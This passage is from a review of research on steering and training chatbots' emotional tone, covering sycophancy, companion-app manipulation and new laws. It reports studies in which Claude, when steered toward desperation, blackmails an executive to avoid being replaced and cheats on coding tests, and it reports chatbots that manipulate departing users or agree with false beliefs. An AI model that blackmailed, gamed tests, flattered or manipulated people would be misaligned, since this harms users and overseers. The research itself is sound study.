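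The average rises steadily with α, but α does not reliably predict the strength of a particular emotion. In Qwen2.5-7B, disgust hardly changes until α is somewhere above 10. In Llama, disgust rises, falls and rises again. Trust can be steered, since it gained 10 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 14 in Llama at α = 50, but it does not change in the largest model.

EmoVec adds v at the model's last layer, where Yong and colleagues found emotional information easiest to detect. The evidence for that choice is indirect, because the classifiers in their published test separated posts by depressed people from other posts, rather than telling the eight emotions apart. Adding v so late also limits its effect. No later layer can use v to determine what an angry reply to a particular message should contain, so v mostly raises the scores of the same set of words at every step. This makes EmoVec similar in effect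 to ECM's emotion vocabulary, although it doesn't use a dictionary.

In one published example, a user feels that life is meaningless and every day is the same. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B's reply describes boredom with routine as "a common emotional experience" and offers suggestions. With steering, the reply says that being stuck in the same routine "sounds really exhausting" and acknowledges that the user feels empty. The steered reply is warmer, and much of the difference comes from a few emotional words.

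In a test on 500 counselling questions, a small extra network chose the emotion and its strength for each question. With this steering, a language model's score for emotional richness rose from 66.1 to 78.8, close to the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash without steering. Its score for completeness barely changed (85.0 to 84.5).

Yong and colleagues compared steering with no steering, but not with asking for the emotion in the prompt. They derived their steering vectors from replies that models wrote when instructed to be emotional, so these models can produce such replies on request. Steering's potential advantage is finer control over the strength of the emotion, but the results in the table cast some doubt on that.

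### Instructions against steering

An instruction can also have a numerical strength. As a language model writes each word, it divides its attention among the earlier tokens, including those of the instruction. InstaBoost, developed by Guardieiro and colleagues, adds a constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens. The arithmetic is the same as in SAGE. If "answer as if you were sad" gets 10% of the attention, B = 1 raises its share to 23%, and B = 3 raises it to 69%. The user's question gets only part of the remaining attention, so too much boosting can produce a very sad reply that doesn't address the question.

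In Guardieiro and colleagues' comparison across six emotions, InstaBoost clearly beat the instruction alone. They also used Llama 3 8B to test five methods that, like EmoVec, change h directly, on 15 tasks that included emotions. They report that InstaBoost did at least as well as these methods and avoided the "fluency collapse" the methods caused.

In Xie and colleagues' test with stored experiences, by contrast, steering worked better for emotion than naming the emotion in the prompt. The two experiments used different models, prompts and classifiers, and each method depends heavily on its settings. Neither method has yet been shown to be better in general, but an instruction is much easier to try first.

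The formula h + αv helps explain why strong steering damages text. Suppose h has length 100 and is at right angles to v. With α = 50, the sum still points mostly along h, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. With α = 500, the similarity is only 0.20, so the sum is nearly the same whatever the user and the model have written so far. At the last layer, this would make the same few words the most probable at every step, and the reply would repeat them.

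The safe value of the steering strength α therefore depends on the length of h, which varies between models and layers. Yong and colleagues saw no repetitive or incoherent text at α = 50, but the same value could produce it in another model. To allow for this, they multiplied the strength by the length of h in their counselling test. Participants in Diallo and colleagues' study found steered texts harder to understand well before the text broke down completely, so checking only for repetition would miss the earlier decline.

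### Which of the CVAE's problems remain

Fluency is no longer a serious problem at ordinary settings. Developers also need far less labelled data. ECM was trained on more than four million labelled replies, whereas EmoVec needs at most 80 pairs per emotion, which a model can write itself. V-VAE and SAGE still require thousands of conversations, but a language model labels them. Errors in those labels can distort training, as errors from ECM's classifier did, and neither project measured how often its labels were wrong.

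Changing the emotional tone of a large language model's reply can still change its content. ChatGPT's lower warmth setting is supposed to make the tone more neutral while keeping replies just as long and complete. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the setting with tips for a job interview. The warmer reply begins "You've got this" and recommends telling a few strong stories and practising out loud. The cooler one recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, neither of which the warmer one mentions, so a user who changed only the tone would get different advice.

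In EmoVec's test, a separate language model measured how similar steered and unsteered replies were in meaning. The similarity fell from 0.92 at α = 5 to 0.80 at α = 50. The gap between 0.92 and a perfect 1 may be partly due to chance, because two unsteered replies to the same message would also differ. Chance does not explain the further fall to 0.80 as easily.

Control is still uneven across emotions, though the hardest emotions to control have changed. Anger and disgust were hardest for ECM, while trust hardly responded to control in EmoVec's largest model and surprise became weaker in Diallo and colleagues' study. A developer therefore has to test each emotion in each model, because control of the one they need may be poor even when the average is good.

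Dependence on automatic judges has, if anything, grown. MojiTalk used the same classifier to choose replies and to score them. In SAGE, Mixtral wrote the notes, chose the replies for further training and was one of the two judges. Zhang and Jaitly recognised the risk of bias and relied mainly on the other judge, GPT-3.5. They used no human raters because they considered language models a cheaper and dependable substitute.

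## What else changes when the tone changes

A developer who makes a chatbot warmer usually wants the same answers in kinder words. The older CVAE systems gave reason to doubt that this is possible, since their replies tended to become less relevant as emotional control improved. With large language models, researchers can test it directly by changing the tone and checking the replies for factual errors.

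### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. They drew equally on six kinds of exchange, such as factual questions, coding and requests for advice, so that training would not favor one kind of task. They then had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to make them warmer. In the prompt, printed in a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed GPT-4o to write as the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate feelings, reassure and say "we", but leave every fact unchanged. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies by hand.

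The researchers then trained Llama 8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the resulting data. They tested them after two passes through the data, because further training hardly made the models' replies any warmer.

The tests used questions with known answers. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall rise was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates had been between 4% and 35%. The rise of 10 to 30 points in the abstract is larger than any of these averages, so it probably describes particular models under particular conditions.

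One question was whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat. The warm Llama-70B replied that it was "so glad" the user had asked and that many such foods can sometimes "sneak in" meat.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added to the same questions a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude to the chatbot or a mistaken belief about the answer.

| What the user added | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
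|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Having users state false beliefs tests for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The original models also made more errors when a user stated a false belief, but warmth training increased this effect.

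### Colder training and other controls

After warmth training, the models scored about the same as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

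The most informative control was to train three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes introduced by the first rewriting would therefore probably be in the cold data too, so they are unlikely to explain the warm models' higher error rates.

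Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold replies were also more direct and concise, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate warmth. The warm prompt also included an instruction to validate the user's feelings, which is close to validating their opinions.

### Was it the warmth or the training?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from training on unsuitable data. They rebuilt the training set from the same source at about ten times the size, and trained three models of around 8 billion parameters on three versions of it. One version kept the original replies, one made them all warm, and one varied the tone by topic. These are the average changes in accuracy across the three models, calculated from the published scores:

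| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone varied by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points | −8.0 points |
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points | −5.0 points |
| Medical questions | −5.0 points | −5.3 points | −4.3 points |

For these small models, training on the original replies reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones, so a drop after warmth training is not evidence that warmth caused it.

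This does not overturn the Oxford result. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold training used larger models and far less data, and it did little harm. The test formats also differed, with Shi and colleagues using multiple choice for the medical and misconception questions and Ibrahim and colleagues having the models answer freely, as a chatbot would. Warmth may be most harmful in free answers, where a model can soften or avoid a correction.

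A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any drop in accuracy it causes can't be due to forgetting. In Ibrahim and colleagues' models, asking for warmth in the prompt produced a smaller and less consistent version of the same problem. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a similar prompt, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. With Llama 8B, the prompt raised accuracy in mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved it in medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%. So warmth can reduce accuracy without any training, but the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

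The finding about sad users also needs more testing. Shi and colleagues put trivia questions into sad, angry, happy or desperate messages. Accuracy fell by 4 points in the original Llama and by 5 in a version trained to be warm. In a DeepSeek model, it fell by 4 points in the original and by 1 in the warm version. Warmth training did not clearly make either model more sensitive to emotion, but these figures average over all four emotions, so the training could still have made the models more sensitive to sadness.

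### Keeping the warmth without the errors

Shi and colleagues got their best results by matching the tone to the task. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, with direct replies for mathematics, professional ones for medicine, firm ones for users who push a mistaken view, and warm ones for emotional support. Most of the earlier losses disappeared. The same happened when all the replies in this set were warm, which supports the argument about unsuitable data.

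Uniform warmth still reduced honesty. The MASK test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. With the smaller training set, uniform warmth lowered Llama's score from 0.50 to 0.27, while varied tone lowered it only to 0.42. For Qwen, uniform warmth lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.22, while varied tone raised it to 0.51. DeepSeek showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

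Varying the tone made the models less reliably empathetic. Shi and colleagues scored empathy in three models with six automatic evaluators, and uniform warmth scored highest in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Sycophancy also persisted, with Llama's rate on a forced-choice test falling only from about 96% to 90%.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples from people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would work.

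### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering can change much more than tone, even though it involves no retraining.

The researchers computed a vector for each of the 171 emotions from the stories Claude had written. They had told Claude not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behavior, speech and circumstances. They averaged the model's internal activity over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions in which activity varied on neutral dialogues, since these probably had little to do with emotion.

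A pattern found this way might reflect little more than vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with ordinary word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Averaging these vectors over similar stories was enough to pick the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Finding such a pattern inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the emotion in any deeper sense.

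Two other kinds of evidence are harder to explain by vocabulary. The first is a test in which a user mentions taking Tylenol and only the number of milligrams changes. As the dose becomes dangerous, the "afraid" pattern grows stronger and the "calm" pattern grows weaker. The second is steering, which Barenholtz says a comparison with word vectors cannot address.

Steering changed which activities Claude chose when offered two. The researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read an option raised that option's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would choose such an option about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile", instead of half the time without steering.

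Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. One test message came from someone who believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and asked how many paintings had not come true. When steered towards "loving" at a strength of 0.1 (10% of the usual size of the model's internal activity), it called the paintings a "profound gift". When steered away from "calm" by the same amount, it swore and ordered the person, in capitals, to see a psychiatrist.

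The largest effects were on misconduct, in two scenarios. In one, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. The other is one of the programming tasks with no honest solution. The table gives the results at a strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the coding test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
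| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model because the released one too often recognises the scenario as a test. Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, so it probably does more than disrupt the model. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the results don't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but with strong anger Claude told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

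Sofroniew and colleagues caution that even these results do not show that Claude feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also treats them as evidence about emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

The study covers a single model whose weights are not public. Research on open models suggests that steering also has side effects in models other than Claude, but that these vary. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* tested steered models on a German voter questionnaire. In Mistral-7B, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and negative ones moved them to the right. Two other models gave almost fixed answers, so they were not a useful test.

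### Three explanations

People who write warmly often avoid contradicting the reader or soften bad news. A model trained on their text may learn to associate warm wording with agreement, so that increasing one also increases the other. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this a possible cause. They also suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness when developers trained the original models.

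Training on new conversations can damage abilities unrelated to tone, as happened with Shi and colleagues' models. A steering vector can also change more than tone. The "loving" vector comes from stories about loving characters, and if those characters seldom contradict anyone, the vector may contain some agreement as well as affection.

Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor playing an assistant. If steering makes that character desperate, the model draws on what it has learned about how desperate people act. Similarly, a model trained to sound like the user's closest friend may also start to spare the user's feelings, as a friend might.

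*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers some support for this last explanation. Training on less agreeable personas made models safer, while their wording became warmer. Changing the personality behind the words can therefore make the wording warmer without making the model more compliant. The paper's own explanation is that warmth and compliance point in similar directions inside the model. But in Mistral and Qwen the two directions had little in common even before training, so this explains less about those models.

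An experiment could separate the three. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same questions. Users would make no mistakes in these questions, so no copy would see an example of correcting a mistake or agreeing with one. The first copy would learn from the original replies, the second from warm replies by a close friend, and the third from replies by a kind but frank nurse. Human raters would check that the friend and the nurse sounded equally warm. The researchers would then test each copy on users with false beliefs.

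| Explanation | Original replies | Warm friend | Warm, frank nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the training text | Few extra errors | Many | Many |
| Imprecise training | Many | Many | Many |
| Change of character | Few extra errors | Many | Few extra errors |

The results would probably be less clear-cut, because the causes can combine. Existing evidence suggests that imprecise training is unlikely to be the only cause, since prompts can lower accuracy too. The evidence is much less helpful for distinguishing the effects of correlation from those of character, because most of the experiments changed the wording and the implied speaker together.

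### When the content should change

The content of a reply should sometimes change with its tone. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, a user asks what to do about a big anniversary party the next day. Two versions of the message differ by one word, with the user describing the marriage as either "really good" or "really hard" lately. Cheerful tips about music would suit the first user but could hurt the second, so a chatbot that gave both the same advice in different tones would be less helpful.

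Accuracy tests can count such changes as failures. When Shi and colleagues put medical questions into emotional messages, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed the person to crisis support instead of answering. Pointing to crisis support may be the most important part of a good reply to someone who really is desperate, but that person still needs an answer to the medical question.

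This defence does not cover most of the errors in the Oxford study. A user's sadness is a good reason to choose different facts, reorder them or leave some for later, but it doesn't change whether a claim is true, such as whether shops sell vegetarian food with meat in it. Claude's unsteered reply to the painter acknowledged that the fear was real and worth addressing, and still explained why the predictions were probably coincidence, which shows that a reply can comfort someone and correct them too. A fair test of a warmer chatbot would therefore count false statements and uncorrected mistakes separately from changes in what the chatbot discusses.

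## Effects on users, misuse and the rules against it

A warm chatbot may cheer someone up for an evening but leave them no better off a month later. People who rate single replies can't detect this, so two research teams ran trials in which people talked for four weeks to chatbots with different emotional styles.

### Trials that lasted a month

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the outcomes the researchers chose in advance: loneliness, contact with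 other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

Outcomes didn't differ significantly between people who used text and those who used one of the voices, but with about 330 people for each style, the trial could have missed small effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often.

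In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with finer control over the chatbot. They trained a steering vector that makes Llama 3.1 70B seek a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest. They used it to make five versions of the chatbot, ranging from the coldest, with the vector subtracted at full strength (−1), to the most relationship-seeking, with it added at full strength (+1). A representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about personal and emotional topics or about UK policy.

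The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one. All differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
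| The chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, because people tired of them slightly and grew to like the colder versions. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same weeks, faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Most effects peaked at a strength of +0.5, so more warmth did not always make a version more attractive. The median model released in 2025 behaved like a version with a strength of about +0.28.

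After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. The emotional-topic group was about the same as a separate group who talked to the chatbot only once, while the policy group was a little better off. People who discussed emotional topics therefore probably missed out on a small benefit rather than being harmed, though people were not assigned to the groups at random.

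Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. Ratings fluctuate, so some people would show this pattern by chance, which makes the comparison between versions better evidence. They estimate that one additional person shows the pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

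The vector changed much more about the replies than their emotional tone. A chatbot that claims a life of its own and confides in the user might create attachment even in fairly flat wording, and the trial cannot separate the effect of such claims and confidences from the effect of tone.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. When a user wants to leave, the app's operator may want them to stay. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how the chatbots respond to goodbyes in a working paper described in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). They had a language model play the user in six apps, exchange four pairs of messages and then send a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all.

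Two people sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user would miss
- claiming to suffer if the user leaves
- pressing the user for an answer
- carrying on as if there had been no goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

The published figure of 37.4% is the share of farewells that five of the apps answered with at least one tactic. It ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none, and including it lowers the share to 31.2%.

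To measure the effect of the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye message. The chatbot answered with one of six replies. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply in that experiment was cooler ("Okay. That's all for now").

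| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to suffer ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Something to miss ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

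The Harvard Gazette reports that engagement after a goodbye rose by up to 14 times. This matches the last row, where people sent 3.37 more messages than the 0.23 they sent after a neutral farewell. The multiple is large because hardly anyone writes again after a neutral farewell. In absolute terms, people sent three or four extra messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer.

The most effective reply works by arousing curiosity and is one of the least emotional. It did not make people more likely to quit. The pleading reply kept them for less than half as long and put many of them off. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas calls tactics that people don't recognise as manipulative "particularly pernicious", because users have no reason to resist them.

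Participants' ratings suggest that curiosity helped to explain the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and that anger helped to explain the extra messages after every tactic, as when people wrote back to object. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither effect. In 250 conversations where people wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. The roles of curiosity and anger are less certain than the effects of the replies, because the researchers randomised the reply but not how people felt. The neutral farewell also closed the conversation, while "one more thing" left it unfinished, and people might have answered even a harmless unfinished remark.

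The audit of the apps' messages can't establish what their operators intended. A pleading goodbye could come from a written instruction, from training that rewarded long sessions, or from training on fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open, though Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pleading. To prove intent, an investigator would need the operator's prompts, training rewards or records of which farewells it had tested.

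### Telling support from manipulation

If a user writes, "I have to go, my dad's funeral is in an hour," a sad reply suits the message. But if the user writes, "Off to bed, night!" and the chatbot answers that it will be lonely without them, the sadness mainly benefits the operator. An emotion classifier would label both replies sad, without distinguishing what the sadness is about or whether it pressures the user to stay.

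In a CVAE chatbot, records of how the system chooses its labels would help an auditor check whether "sad" tends to follow bad news or goodbyes. With a large language model, the auditor would look in the prompt for an instruction to sound sad at those moments. If the habit came from training, there may be no such instruction, and the auditor would have to compare the chatbot's replies to pairs of messages that differ only in whether the user is leaving.

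An operator could test who benefits from emotional farewells by randomly assigning users to an emotional or a neutral one and later asking whether they were glad of the extra time. Even a clear pattern in the labels would not show this. If the emotional wording benefits users, they should be at least as satisfied as those who got the neutral farewell, and they should still approve of the wording after learning why the chatbot uses it. De Freitas and colleagues found longer sessions without more enjoyment, which suggests that the wording benefits the operator.

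The test has to run for weeks. An operator who relied on only the first day of Kirk and colleagues' trial would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. The test matters most for models trained to cause an emotion, because that training rewards the user's reaction whether or not it is good for the user.

### The rules in December 2026

New York has gone furthest in regulating a chatbot's emotional style. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not offer to anyone under 18:

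| Clause | Prohibited feature |
|---|---|
| a | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or experiences human emotions |
| b | Implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them |
| c | Presenting output as the chatbot's own opinions or as emotional appeals |
| d | Flattery or sycophancy |
| e | Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions |
| f | Using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago |
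| g | Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature |
| h | Other simulated companionship or deception that the attorney general adds by regulation |
| i | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse |
| j | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help |
| k | Putting engagement above the chatbot's safety guardrails |
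| l | Sexually explicit material |

The law covers almost any generative chatbot that holds ongoing conversations, including general assistants. It exempts customer service, research and technical tools that cannot discuss anything else, as well as systems a business uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

Clause (a) concerns emotions the chatbot seems to have. The reply "I'm furious for you" attributes anger to the chatbot. ECM's "The traffic is too bad!" sounds angry without doing so, but a court might still decide that consistently angry wording suggests human anger.

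Other states regulate fewer aspects of a chatbot's tone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion-chatbot laws on 1 September. They included New York for a 2025 law, so its October law does not add a state to the count. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to help. All except New York's and Rhode Island's also add protections for minors, which generally include measures against emotional manipulation.

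Washington requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to leave, cut down their use or delete the account (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*). Oregon bars chatbots from simulating emotional distress when a minor wants to end the conversation (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) describes the two laws as a new generation of laws regulating engagement and design, following California's first broad law for minors in 2025.

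The European Union has no law specifically about companion chatbots, but Article 5 of its AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. It applies to adults as well as children. An AI system falls under the ban if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that

- have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior
- appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision
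- lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and
- cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

A regulator need not prove that the operator aimed to distort behavior, because the effect is enough. Proving significant harm is harder. The same article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation, again only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

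China's rules for human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies issued them jointly, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The rules, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication in ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments and measures against addiction among the duties, with extra protection for minors and elderly users.

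### A sad goodbye under each rule

An operator could set the emotion label to "sad" whenever a user says goodbye. The chatbot might then reply, "I get so lonely when you leave."

| Rule | In effect | Users protected | Would it catch this reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | From 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked | Very probably, as a claim to human emotion and perhaps as an emotional appeal |
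| Washington, HB 2225 | From 2027 | Users the operator knows are minors, and users of chatbots directed at minors | Yes, since the law names simulated loneliness |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | From 2027 | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | Yes, if loneliness counts as emotional distress |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Since February 2025 | Everyone | Only if the manipulation is serious and significant harm is likely |
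| China's interim measures | Since July 2026 | Users of continuing emotional services | Possibly, under the duties against addiction |

An extra half-minute of chatting is hardly significant harm, so a single reply like this would probably be lawful in the EU. The case against nightly pleading that kept a depressed user awake would be much stronger.

None of the three state rules applies to an adult in the United States whose age the operator has checked, but general consumer-protection law might. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

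The calmer reply, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," kept people in the conversation longest in the experiment, but it is harder to regulate. Oregon's rule for goodbyes seems not to cover it because it simulates no distress. Washington's list of examples doesn't include it either, but the state's general ban on techniques that prolong an emotional relationship might cover it. New York's attorney general could add it under clause (h). Rules that focus on emotional wording tend to cover the tactics that users already notice and dislike.

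Operators could comply by switching the label to "neutral" at every goodbye, but the user on the way to a funeral would get a cold reply. A better system would allow sadness about the user's loss but not about the user leaving the chat. A label such as "sad" covers both, so the developer would have to make the distinction in the prompt or check the finished reply.

### Objections to the rules

The most common complaint is that the rules are vague. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected to the bill's vague definitions and called for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. In Levy's report, Gluck makes a similar point about New York, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." The objection is strongest for flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues could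 use false beliefs to test for sycophancy, but that test doesn't work for "What a great question!", which is neither true nor false. The ban on simulating distress when a user says goodbye is much easier to test, because the trigger and the forbidden response are both fairly clear.

Age checks affect adults too. New York's law bars the twelve features for every user until the operator has determined that the user is not a minor, so an adult who refuses the check gets the restricted chatbot. Declaring oneself an adult is not enough. The Business Council (2026), a New York employers' group, raised privacy and security concerns about an earlier version of the bill. The final text addresses some of these concerns by requiring operators to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and generally to delete the data immediately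 afterwards. Adults must still show that they are not minors before they can use a chatbot that, for example, offers opinions.

The age limit also groups teenagers with young children. *Comments on NY S 9051* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objected that the first version treated a 16-year-old researching a school project like a 7-year-old playing games, and proposed covering only children under 13. The final law kept the limit at 18. A lower limit would exclude teenagers, who may be especially likely to form attachments to companion chatbots.

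Some users would lose support they value. The Washington State Legislature acknowledged that companions may offer "accessible emotional support", and De Freitas told Karpas that his earlier research had found companions made people feel less lonely. Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit, but their result is an average over the general adult population, which could hide a benefit for the loneliest. Coldness can also be unpleasant. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

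In New York, clauses (e) and (f) of the new law will stop a chatbot from asking a 16-year-old about an exam that worried them the day before. The chatbot can still respond kindly if the teenager brings up the exam. Kirk and colleagues studied only adults, so it is unknown whether minors are better off without such questions. The state's earlier companion law still applies, so chatbots it covers must still respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.
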